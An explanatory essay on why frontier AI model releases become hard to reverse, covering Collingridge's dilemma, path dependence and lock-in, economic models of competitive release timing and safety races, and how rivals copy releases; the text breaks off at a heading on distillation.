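# Rapid release of frontier AI models: how copying and business dependence make it hard to reverse

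## How a release can become hard to reverse

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers release these models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users reach it over the internet, so the company can switch off their access. With open weights, the developer publishes the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and run them. If a model turns out to do harm, how far anyone can undo its release depends a good deal on what other people have done since.

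One account of why undoing it gets harder runs through five steps:

1. A developer releases a frontier model. Rivals learn from the release that the thing can be done and that people will pay for it.
2. Rivals release comparable models, as several did after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Customers now have a choice of suppliers, which makes it less risky to build on the technology. The first developer can no longer take the ability out of circulation by withdrawing its own model.
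3. Businesses build products and routines on the models. This creates a group of people who lose money or working time if the models go away.
4. The withdrawal cost rises, meaning the total loss to everyone affected if a released model goes out of use. A developer or a government that considers withdrawal has to set that loss against a harm that may still be uncertain.
5. Developers give themselves less time for the next safety decision (whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model because of the harm it might do), because rivals are close behind and customers are waiting. The next release then starts the sequence again from a higher level of dependence.

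The full sequence is a hypothesis, and the evidence for its parts varies widely in strength. Release dates are public, so anyone can check how quickly rivals follow. Surveys and revenue figures give evidence of business adoption, but a business can use a model without depending on it. The losses and disruption from withdrawing a model that people rely on become fully clear only when someone withdraws one. The link to safety decisions is the hardest to observe because companies make those decisions in private. It is not obvious even in theory, since a developer who knows that a release is hard to reverse has a reason to take longer over it. The last step follows only if pressure from rivals and customers outweighs that reason.

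### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. While a technology is young, people could still control it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

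Studying a technology before release can reveal only some of its effects. The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects become visible only as people build it into products, spread it and fit it into economic life. This use also makes the technology harder to remove.

The speed of a release matters because it affects whether people recognise a harm before the model becomes hard to withdraw. Rapid copying and adoption make withdrawal hard sooner. They may also reveal harms sooner, since large numbers of users find faults that a small group of testers misses, and this is a serious argument for releasing early. But some harms take years to appear however many people use the model. In those cases, faster adoption only means that more people depend on the model by the time anyone discovers the harm.

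The use of leaded petrol was eventually reversed, but only after decades, and ignorance of the risks cannot fully explain the delay, so the case only partly fits the dilemma. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925 at which many experts warned of the likely effects on health. The phase-out began only in the 1970s, and in Europe a 1998 protocol started one that ran until 2005.

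Collingridge wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and at little expense. He did not conclude that society should block any technology whose effects it cannot foresee. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers tend to stop at corrigibility and neglect his other proposals, such as keeping several technical options open so that nobody has to rely on one, managing how entrenched a technology becomes, and making its performance less sensitive to error. He also thought that a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure. On this view, how hard a release is to reverse depends partly on choices, many of which developers and customers make before anything has gone wrong.

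### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists in the 1980s worked out one way that the entrenchment Collingridge described can grow from small beginnings without anyone intending it. They call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as present conditions. Lock-in occurs when people keep using a technology because leaving it would take more money or effort than staying, even if something else would be better.

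The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), traces the layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter so that its typebars would clash less often. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its teachers had adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

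David named three conditions that together locked in the QWERTY layout. The parts of the system had to fit each other, because a keyboard is worth more to an office if typists already know it (he called this technical interrelatedness). The system became cheaper for each user as more people joined it. And the investment was close to irreversible, since a typist cannot easily unlearn a layout. He also noted that manufacturers adapted to typists, because they could change their keys at low cost while typists could not easily change their habits. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. A downstream business, meaning one whose product or operations run on another company's model, may be in a position similar to the typist's once its software and its staff's habits depend on that model.

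The economist W. Brian Arthur turned the idea into a formal model, in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and then in the article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). With the numbers that Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, uses to explain it, the model goes like this:

1. Two technologies, A and B, compete. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each has to choose on arrival and keep the choice.
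2. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. If nobody has adopted either, an adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the favourite and 8 from the other.
3. Each technology improves with use, so its payoff rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters.
4. At first everyone follows their own taste, and the lead of A over B wanders up and down like the running score in a game of coin tossing.
5. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its advantage from use is larger than the 2 points of taste that favour B. From then on even people who prefer B choose A, and the lead can only grow.

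In general, the threshold is the difference in taste divided by the gain per earlier adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. With a fair coin, it takes about 440 tosses on average for either heads or tails to lead by more than 20. Arthur showed that with an unlimited supply of adopters, one technology takes over the market with probability one. He also showed that an observer who knows everyone's preferences but not the order in which adopters arrive cannot predict which technology it will be.

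Neither technology is better for everyone in that version. In a second version, all adopters have the same payoffs. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 for every ten adopters, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A because 10 is more than 4, and everyone after does the same. Yet B would be better for all of them once more than thirty had adopted it. A government that wanted to move the next adopter to B with a subsidy would have to pay more than 6 at the start, more than 11 after fifty adoptions of A, and more than 15 after ninety. This subsidy is the closest thing in the theory to a rising withdrawal cost, and it rises even though each adopter chooses the technology with the higher payoff at the time.

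Arthur's model fits AI models only loosely, though. His adopters cannot wait and never switch, and his technologies have no owners who could cut prices to attract them. A business that subscribes monthly to a hosted AI model can leave next month, and the developer can lower the price to keep it. Arthur's model seems to describe the spread of a general way of working better than the success of any one company's product.

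### How common is bad lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis centred their objection on the absence of owners. If B is better in the long run, its owner can sell it below cost to the first adopters and earn the money back later. A market ends up with an avoidable mistake only if somebody can see the better choice but fails to profit from it, while the adopters see only their own immediate payoff. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they call these "very restrictive conditions" and distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, early choices have lasting effects but do no damage. In the second, people choose sensibly given what they know, but later learn that another path would have been better. Only the third involves an error that somebody could feasibly have avoided or could still correct, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it happens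 much.

The historical evidence largely supports the skeptics of lock-in on the famous cases. David had cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that these experiments were dubious and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent. Donald Norman, an ergonomics expert whom Puffert consulted, estimates about 10 percent. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and finds that QWERTY was a highly efficient adaptation to the needs and machines of its time. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no lock-in to inferior products in their laboratory experiments. They concluded in 2009, in a passage quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), that theorists worry about such lock-in far more than is warranted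 in real markets.

British coal wagons are a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis. Railways kept using small, antiquated wagons until after the Second World War, although Puffert reports an estimate that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. Ownership was scattered among collieries and other firms, the rules required compensation for the owners, and a railway gained little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced after nationalisation changed their ownership. Liebowitz and Margolis would still ask whether the gain would have covered the cost of changing the institutions earlier, and that is not settled.

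Their objection matters less for reversing a release than it first appears to. They deny that markets often stay with a worse product when a better one is worth the move, but they accept that moving is expensive, and their defence of staying put often rests on that expense. They also accept that second-degree path dependence is common, with outcomes that are "regrettable and costly to change", which is the problem Collingridge's dilemma describes. According to Puffert, David argued in 1987 that path dependence is sometimes of interest precisely because lock-in can come before anyone knows what the different paths are worth. Robin Cowan's account of nuclear power, which Puffert also summarises, describes such a case. Cold War governments rushed a submarine reactor design into civilian use to demonstrate peaceful uses of the atom, and the experience engineers then gained with it made it the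 rational choice for later plants, whatever its original merits.

### What there is to reverse

Irreversibility here is a matter of degree. A release is harder to reverse the more it costs to withdraw and the less of its effect withdrawal undoes. A release can be hard to reverse in one of these ways but not the other. A company can delete a download page for open weights at almost no cost, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have. Switching off a widely used hosted model might stop nearly all use of it and be ruinously expensive for the businesses that rely on it.

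It also depends on what someone is trying to reverse. There are at least four candidates, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another:

- **A model version.** The developer puts the previous version back (a rollback) or switches the model off. The suspension in June 2026 of Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, belongs here.
- **A supplier relationship.** A customer moves to another company's model, or a supplier cuts a customer off. The obstacle is the switching cost: money, time and lost quality.
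- **A published model or method.** Once strangers hold the weights, or have read how a technique works, the publisher has no means of making them give it back.
- **Society's use of the technology.** Millions of people and firms would have to stop doing something, and no single party has a switch for that.

A keyboard layout is easy for one person to change but very hard to change for everyone. Anyone can switch the layout on a computer in a minute or so, and switch it back. The Apple IIc of the 1980s even had a built-in switch for going from QWERTY to Dvorak. It worked, but it had no effect on what everyone else had learned, and David doubted that people would use it much. Changing manufacturers is easy too, because they all sell QWERTY keyboards and typists keep their skill. But nobody can make the world forget QWERTY, and no government or company has seriously tried to move every typist,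 school and office to a different layout.

Copying by rivals can make a single model easier to withdraw while making the underlying ability harder to remove from the world. If five comparable models are on sale, a customer who loses one can move to another, so withdrawing any single model may well cause less disruption. But no developer can remove the ability by withdrawing its own model, and more businesses will have felt safe enough to build on it. The amount of disruption caused by a rollback or outage at one supplier is therefore poor evidence of whether society could give up the technology.

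## Why competition brings release dates forward

A developer that has finished training a model must decide how long to keep testing it. When a rival is close behind, the developer stands to lose more with each further week of testing. It may respond with preemption, which means releasing the model earlier than it otherwise would in order to release before the rival. Most economic work on this choice is theoretical. Economists model what a developer gains and loses by waiting, and work out when it would release the model.

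### When a firm stops testing

Suppose that a newly trained model may contain a serious flaw, and that each week of testing removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. Four quantities then settle the release date:

- p₀ is the chance of a serious flaw when testing begins.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the testing time that cuts this chance to about 37 percent of its starting value.
- L is the loss to the firm if it releases the model with the flaw.
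- c is the cost to the firm of each week of waiting.

After t weeks the chance of a flaw is p₀·exp(−t/τ), so the firm's expected cost is:

C(t) = p₀·exp(−t/τ)·L + c·t

The first term falls as testing goes on and the second rises. Another week makes sense as long as it removes more expected loss than it costs. The firm stops when the two are equal, at (p₀·L/τ)·exp(−t/τ) = c, and solving for t gives the best testing time:

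t∗ = τ·ln(p₀·L/(τ·c))

If p₀·L is no larger than τ·c, even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, and the firm releases at once.

In this invented example, the model starts with a 30 percent chance of a serious flaw, the flaw would cost the firm $2,000 million, τ is 4 weeks, and waiting costs $15 million a week. The first week of testing removes about $133 million of expected loss and the ninth removes about $18 million. A full tenth week would remove only about $14 million, less than the cost of waiting, so the firm stops after 9.2 weeks. The table adds two variations, one in which a rival raises the cost of waiting and one in which the firm counts everyone's losses, which are assumed to be five times its own.

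| Case (invented numbers) | Cost of a week's wait | Loss from a flaw | Best testing time | Flaw risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm without a close rival | $15m | $2,000m | 9.2 weeks | 3% |
| Firm with a close rival | $60m | $2,000m | 3.7 weeks | 12% |
| All of society's loss counted | $15m | $10,000m | 15.6 weeks | 0.6% |

The flaw risk at the best release date is τ·c/L. It doesn't depend on the starting risk p₀, so a firm with a worse model tests for longer and releases at the same risk. But if pressure from a rival makes waiting cost four times as much, the firm accepts four times the risk. Flaws that testing can't find because they show only in wide use add a constant to the risk but don't change the best date.

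### What a rival adds to the cost of waiting

The extra $45 million a week in the second row is the expected loss from the rival releasing first. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of doing so each week, and that coming second would cost the firm $900 million through lost customers and lower prices. Each week of waiting then adds an expected loss of 0.05 × $900 million = $45 million to the $15 million in postponed income.

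Most of that $900 million would go to the rival, though, so society as a whole has little reason to count it. That is why the third row goes back to $15 million. The firm with a rival tests for about 12 weeks less than would be best for everyone. About 6.4 of those weeks would be missing even without a rival, because the firm ignores losses that fall on others. The rival accounts for the remaining 5.5. How much of the hurry comes from each source matters to anyone who wants to change it, and the published models give very different answers.

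When businesses depend on a model, the cost of a mistake (L) rises, which is a reason to test for longer, but the cost of waiting (c) may rise too. In the formula, only the ratio L/c affects the release date, so if both double, the firm tests for exactly as long as before. The last step of the full sequence, in which dependence shortens the time for safety decisions, therefore requires c to grow by a larger factor than L, which isn't guaranteed.

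So far, the rival has appeared only as a number in the cost of waiting. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary preprint, treats it as a second decision-maker. Two labs start developing models at the same time, and the models improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The first lab to release gets a share α of the market, which is more than half because customers who have built on its model would have to pay to switch. The other lab gets the rest. Better models also do less harm, but neither lab takes the harm into account.

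A lab alone in the market would wait until further improvement no longer made up for the delay in its profits. With two labs, each wants to release just before the other, so they choose earlier and earlier dates until an early release with the larger market share is worth no more than a later release of a better product with the smaller share. Qi calculates the dates for α = 0.7 and a discount rate of 0.1, in arbitrary units of time. The first release comes at 0.38, compared with 2.40 for a lone lab and 2.64 for the date that is best for society. Under Qi's quality formula, the early model has reached 32 percent of the highest possible quality, compared with 93 percent at the socially best date.

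In Qi's analysis, competition causes almost all of the rush to release. A lab with no rival waits nearly as long as society would want, even if it cares nothing about harm to others. That result depends heavily on the assumption that whatever makes an AI model safer also makes it sell better. The assumption holds for some safety testing, since customers dislike unreliable products. But a customer may not mind that a model would help a stranger write malicious software, so a lab with no rival would have much less reason to test for that.

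Qi's model also doesn't really explain why frontier releases bunch together. Qi attributes the bunching to an equilibrium in which both labs release at 0.38. But on the same numbers, a lab whose rival releases at 0.38 earns about 0.15 by matching it and about 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting the smaller share. One early release followed by one late release fits these numbers better.

Qi compares remedies and finds that a compulsory waiting period backfires if labs have to freeze their models when it begins. Labs rush to start the period earlier, so the model comes out on the same date as before but less finished. If labs can keep improving the model while they wait, the delay raises quality. A minimum quality standard doesn't cause the same rush, because a lab can't meet it just by starting the process earlier. A tax equal to the harm moves the release only from 0.38 to 0.78, since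 labs still gain from being first.

### Races in which the loser also suffers

An ordinary business mistake hurts the firm that makes it and perhaps its customers. Much of the theory about AI races deals with a mistake so large that it would hurt every competitor, whoever made it. Theoretical models differ on whether this shared risk would make competitors more careful.

The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which appeared as a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to rule out a disaster). Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. If the winner's caution is 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 percent, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing. The model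 also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to another team that succeeds safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

With two teams that know each other's skill, the outcome takes only a few steps to find:

1. Let the more skilled team lead by 0.2, and let enmity be 0.5.
2. If the leader chooses a caution of s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − 0.2.
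3. Overtaking gives that team a payoff of about s − 0.2. Staying behind gives it half of s, because it half-minds losing.
4. Overtaking therefore pays whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader can't afford to be more careful than that. The chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safe limit falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. A smaller lead has a similar effect. *Racing to the Precipice* also finds more generally that extra teams and extra enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does.

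Surprisingly, the risk in this model rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much caution it must give up to get ahead, while a team without that information might give up caution and gain nothing. But the teams in the model choose once and never react to each other, and the race ends when one of them builds the only AI there is to build. The model therefore fits a market with a new release every few months rather poorly.

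Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster makes no difference to whether competitors race. Two rivals are about to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe, and the leader takes a prize V or most of it. Otherwise both sides suffer a loss D. In the extreme case where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

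- Leader: π·V − (1 − π)·D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)·D

The loss from disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever the prize, V, is above I/π. With invented values of I = $10 billion, D = $200 billion and π = 0.8, a competitor would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than $12.5 billion. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if the prize is above $62.5 billion, and for the two sides together only above $112.5 billion. Between $12.5 billion and $62.5 billion, each side deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this the suicide region. Doubling D leaves the lower boundary unchanged and raises the upper one to $112.5 billion, so a larger disaster widens the region.

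This result depends on the follower's line, which assumes that if one side holds back, the other deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. The payoffs include no case in which both hold back for another month and the technology becomes safer, although π rises with research time in Tan's own formula. If a competitor believed its rival might also hold back, it would compare different payoffs, and D would no longer cancel. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a severe enough disaster does make mutual restraint stable, and attributes the difference to their modelling the situation before the race has begun. Tan's version may be a fair description of a lab that knows a rival is about to release, but it seems much less convincing for a choice that labs make repeatedly over several years.

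Tan's more useful idea concerns labs that each think they are the safer one. If a lab puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent, the disaster terms no longer cancel. Leading then has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium, equal to D times the difference, or 200 × 0.1 = 20. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the lab would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. The benefit is real if the lab is right about its rival, but two labs can't each be safer than the other, and in the model both rush because each believes it is the safer one.

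*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that are restrained by the threat of a shared disaster. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance, and can see and respond to what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm has advanced beyond what that knowledge can handle. Once one has, a disaster may strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

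The result depends on how dangerous it is to go beyond the safe level. Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2 and β = 1 in one illustration, with safety advancing at half the firms' top speed. If the rate of disaster is constant above the safe level, the outcomes are as follows:

- Below a rate of 0.5, the two firms can't sustain restraint. Racing together makes both of their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, which outweighs the danger.
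- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing (advancing together at the speed of safety) are both stable. Each firm would prefer pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it will do so only if it expects the other to respond.
- Above 1, racing is no longer stable. The danger is large enough that a firm gains by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never does.

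In this model, the risk of disaster still affects a firm's decision because the firm's own speed changes the risk it faces. In Tan's model, the risk cancels out because the rival brings on the same danger whatever the firm does. Which model is more accurate probably depends on the market. A lab with a clear lead has a good deal of influence over how far the technology advances, much more than a lab closely matched with its rivals.

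Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information from the 2013 result. In their model, each firm develops internally for a period before outsiders can see its progress. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if this hidden period is short enough. If it is too long, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival can punish it. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams can use information only to decide how much caution to drop, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to respond when a rival starts racing. Frontier developers see and respond to each other's releases, so the later model looks more realistic on this point.

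The model still leaves out a lot. It has only two firms, no newcomer can join, and neither firm can spend money to make safety advance faster. Both firms know how dangerous their position is, which is one of the main things real developers dispute. The firms choose a speed of development, and a release date enters the model only through the hidden period.

### How much difference the number of labs makes

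*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a race among three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to put into making models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any lab destroys what all three own. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning it.

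| Case in Gan's model | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, a head start counts half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs under one common rule | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, a lab in the race accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the accumulated danger by at least 8.3 percentage points. (Gan measures danger as a sum of monthly rates, so these aren't quite points of probability.) Labs under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 points. Impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3 points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

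As Gan says, these figures describe a scenario. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe from racing comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest therefore plays a large part mostly because of the assumed speed. Its part is also smaller when racing is less dangerous. Gan estimates that the contest accounts for an average of 65 percent of the difference between racing and the common rule when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent. Below about 12 percent, no strength of contest produces the assumed race.

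Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that having more competitors is worse, and in Qi's model more firms lead to earlier releases. These results support each other less than they appear to, because Qi's and Gan's depend on how they model an additional lab. Qi assumes that the first lab keeps the same large share of the market however many rivals it has, so the only effect of an additional lab is to make coming second worse. Adding a third lab to Qi's example moves the first release from 0.38 to about 0.17. Gan's main calculation keeps the industry's total danger at any given speed fixed when labs join, so each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the harm it causes. If every lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, an additional competitor can lead each lab to race less hard. Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, but only because there are more labs that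 could cause an accident.

In the model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If one of the three labs slows to the rule's speed, the other two reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. But the labs in this model choose one speed and keep to it, so a lab can't offer to slow down on the condition that others follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other in this way, and their restraint depends on it.

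### Does copying hurry a release or slow it down?

If rivals can copy a model quickly, its developer can charge premium prices for only a short time. One view is that this speeds up releases, because each week of delay uses up some of that time. The opposite view is that it removes a reason to hurry, because being first is no longer worth much. Both arguments are valid, but they apply to different kinds of copying.

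Copying that can start only after release reduces the pressure to release early. The clearest case is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other model's abilities. A rival can't begin until it has access to those outputs. If the developer tests for another month, the copy also arrives a month later, and the period of premium prices stays the same length. In the earlier example, coming second cost the firm $900 million, which could represent a premium of $75 million a week over a 12-week lead. If copying cuts the lead to 4 weeks, being first is worth only $300 million, and the cost of waiting falls from $60 million to $30 million a week. The best testing time then rises from 3.7 to 6.4 weeks.

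Suppose a rival is developing a comparable model independently and will be ready in twelve weeks, whatever the first developer does. Every week of testing then uses up a week of premium income, so each week of waiting costs $15 million plus the $75 million premium. The best testing time drops to 2 weeks, with a flaw risk of 18 percent. But if the rival will be ready in three weeks, two weeks of testing leaves at most one week of premium to collect, which isn't worth the extra risk. The firm does better to test for the full 9.2 weeks and let the rival release first. On these numbers, the turning point comes when the rival is about four and a half weeks away, so a rival due somewhat later than that causes more haste than one due sooner.

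The published models divide in much the same way. In Tan's model, the follower can receive a share of the prize instead of nothing. With the numbers above, giving the follower 25 percent doubles how much the prize must be worth before anyone rushes for it, from 12.5 to 25. With equal shares, nobody gains by being first. Tan has in mind an agreement to share the proceeds, but a rival who can copy the product and win half the customers would have the same effect on the incentive to rush.

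Gan goes furthest in this direction, arguing that if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each lab would take into account all the danger it added, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this because delays restore a head start, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The argument assumes that every lab shares its findings immediately, so we can learn little from it about a market in which a leader keeps its methods secret and others reconstruct them some months later.

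Qi finds that competition can either delay or hasten release. In the basic model, a smaller advantage for the first lab leads to a later release. But when Qi lets the slower of the two labs publish its model for anyone to use, the leader releases earlier, rushing to profit before free alternatives arrive. The second result fits the case of a rival whose timing doesn't depend on the leader's. Qi supports this result with a short verbal argument and no worked numbers, and describes the overall effect on welfare as ambiguous.

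Copying also keeps more rivals close to the frontier in the next round, which raises the chance each week that one of them releases first. The expected loss from waiting another week is that chance multiplied by the value of being first. If copying cuts the value of being first to a third and doubles the weekly chance of losing it, the product still falls, and the firm in the example tests for 4.8 weeks instead of 3.7. But if customers tend to stay with the supplier they chose first, a rival that copies the model doesn't gain its customers. The value of being first then hardly falls while the chance of losing it rises, so copying brings releases forward. The effect of copying therefore depends on how easily customers switch and how long leads last, both of which can be measured. Where leads are short and switching is easy, copying probably slows releases down.

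### Evidence from a race among biologists

Nobody has measured how rivalry changes the quality of frontier AI releases across many cases. The best evidence of how rivalry affects quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams often work on the same protein, and being first to publish its structure brings credit.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that dates from 1971. The study is possible partly because the bank records objective measures of each structure's quality, so the researchers didn't have to rely on citations or opinions. It is also possible because the data give an unusually good measure of the effort that went into each project, as Clancy points out in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*.

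The study's reasoning resembles the stopping rule for testing. In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist decides how long to let a project mature by weighing the value of better work against the risk that someone else publishes first. Promising proteins attract more teams, which raises that risk, so the model predicts that scientists will hurry most, and do their worst work, on the most important structures.

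Hill and Stein found that protein structures with higher potential, judged by what was known beforehand, drew more competition. Scientists finished these structures faster and at lower quality. Because important proteins may also be harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose type of employment gives them less reason to care about publication and priority. Among them, the links between potential, speed and poor quality were weaker. Difficulty alone should have affected both groups, so the comparison supports the view that racing caused a good part of the decline in quality. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of bringing the low-quality structures up to standard at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

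These scientists were hurrying for a fairly modest prize. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) compared the winners and losers of such races in the same data. Winners received more attention, but the losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. So a contest can lower quality even when the loser still gets something, whereas the winner gets everything in the extreme version of Tan's model. The loss that competitors expect from coming second may be enough to make them rush.

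This evidence shows that skilled people, in a field where others can check their work, spent less time on it because somebody else might finish first. There is no obvious reason why AI developers would be immune to that pressure. But the quality of a protein structure is a matter of precision, not safety. A poor structure can mislead other researchers until someone redoes it, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits, angry customers and a government investigation, so L in the stopping rule is probably much larger for the developer. c is probably much larger too, because a company can lose far more from a week's delay than a laboratory can. The size of the effect in AI depends on which of the two has grown by more, and we can't tell that from the biology. The evidence does suggest that the incentive matters more than the character of the people involved, because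 scientists in the same field, working with the same methods, hurried less when their jobs depended less on being first.

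## How rivals copy a release, and how fast

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. Within a week the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cut-price Opus. Z.ai almost certainly didn't copy Opus 4.6 in that time. As Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* points out, nobody has suggested that GLM-5 borrows from Opus, and Z.ai could hardly have trained such a model in six days. GLM-5 was also well behind Opus 4.6 in capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests (benchmarks) into one capability score, which is 155.3 for Opus 4.6 and 146.6 for GLM-5. GLM-5's score is about the level of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

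Lead time is the time between one developer's release and the first comparable release by a rival. It can be short because the rival copied the release, because the rival was already building the same thing, or because "comparable" is defined loosely. The reason matters because a rival developing independently can put more pressure on the leader to release sooner than a rival that must wait for something to copy.

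### What a release gives away

Rivals learn from any release that its capabilities are achievable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. A follower knows that the research direction isn't a dead end, but it still has to work out the method, run the experiments, find the computing power and train a model. Training alone might take three months.

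In protein research, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program, and for some months outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built its own program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only half the computing power. DeepMind published its full method on the same day that the academic team published its own, so the team had built RoseTTAFold without it. A developer can prevent this kind of copying only by keeping quiet about the result, which is difficult for a company with a product to sell.

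Published methods save a follower many failed experiments, but it still needs data, chips and engineers who can make those methods work at full scale. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that reading other people's papers doesn't spare them most of the work. Leaders can publish less, or later, and most now say little about how they build their best models. They also read what their rivals publish, and a lab with ten times the computing power can use a published method just as well as one with less, so the method alone doesn't narrow the gap.

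Staff who change employer bring knowledge that the papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and how long to persist with one that seems to be failing. But each of them knows only part of the system, and the new employer has to supply the computing power and the rest of the team. Contracts are a weak defence in California, where several of the leading developers are based, because state law voids most agreements not to join a competitor. Confidentiality agreements still hold, but they are hard to enforce against what a person remembers. High pay probably does more than contracts to keep staff. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers also move from smaller labs to richer ones, so the leading developers gain knowledge this way too.

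Product features are the easiest thing to imitate. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent (a program that lets a model edit and run software on a programmer's computer). OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April and Google released Gemini CLI in June. Independent programmers had built such tools before any of the three companies, so Anthropic was partly a follower itself. An imitator gets a design that customers have already tried, but still needs a model good enough to work inside it. The leader can do very little to prevent this, because competitors can see any feature it shows to customers.

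### Distillation

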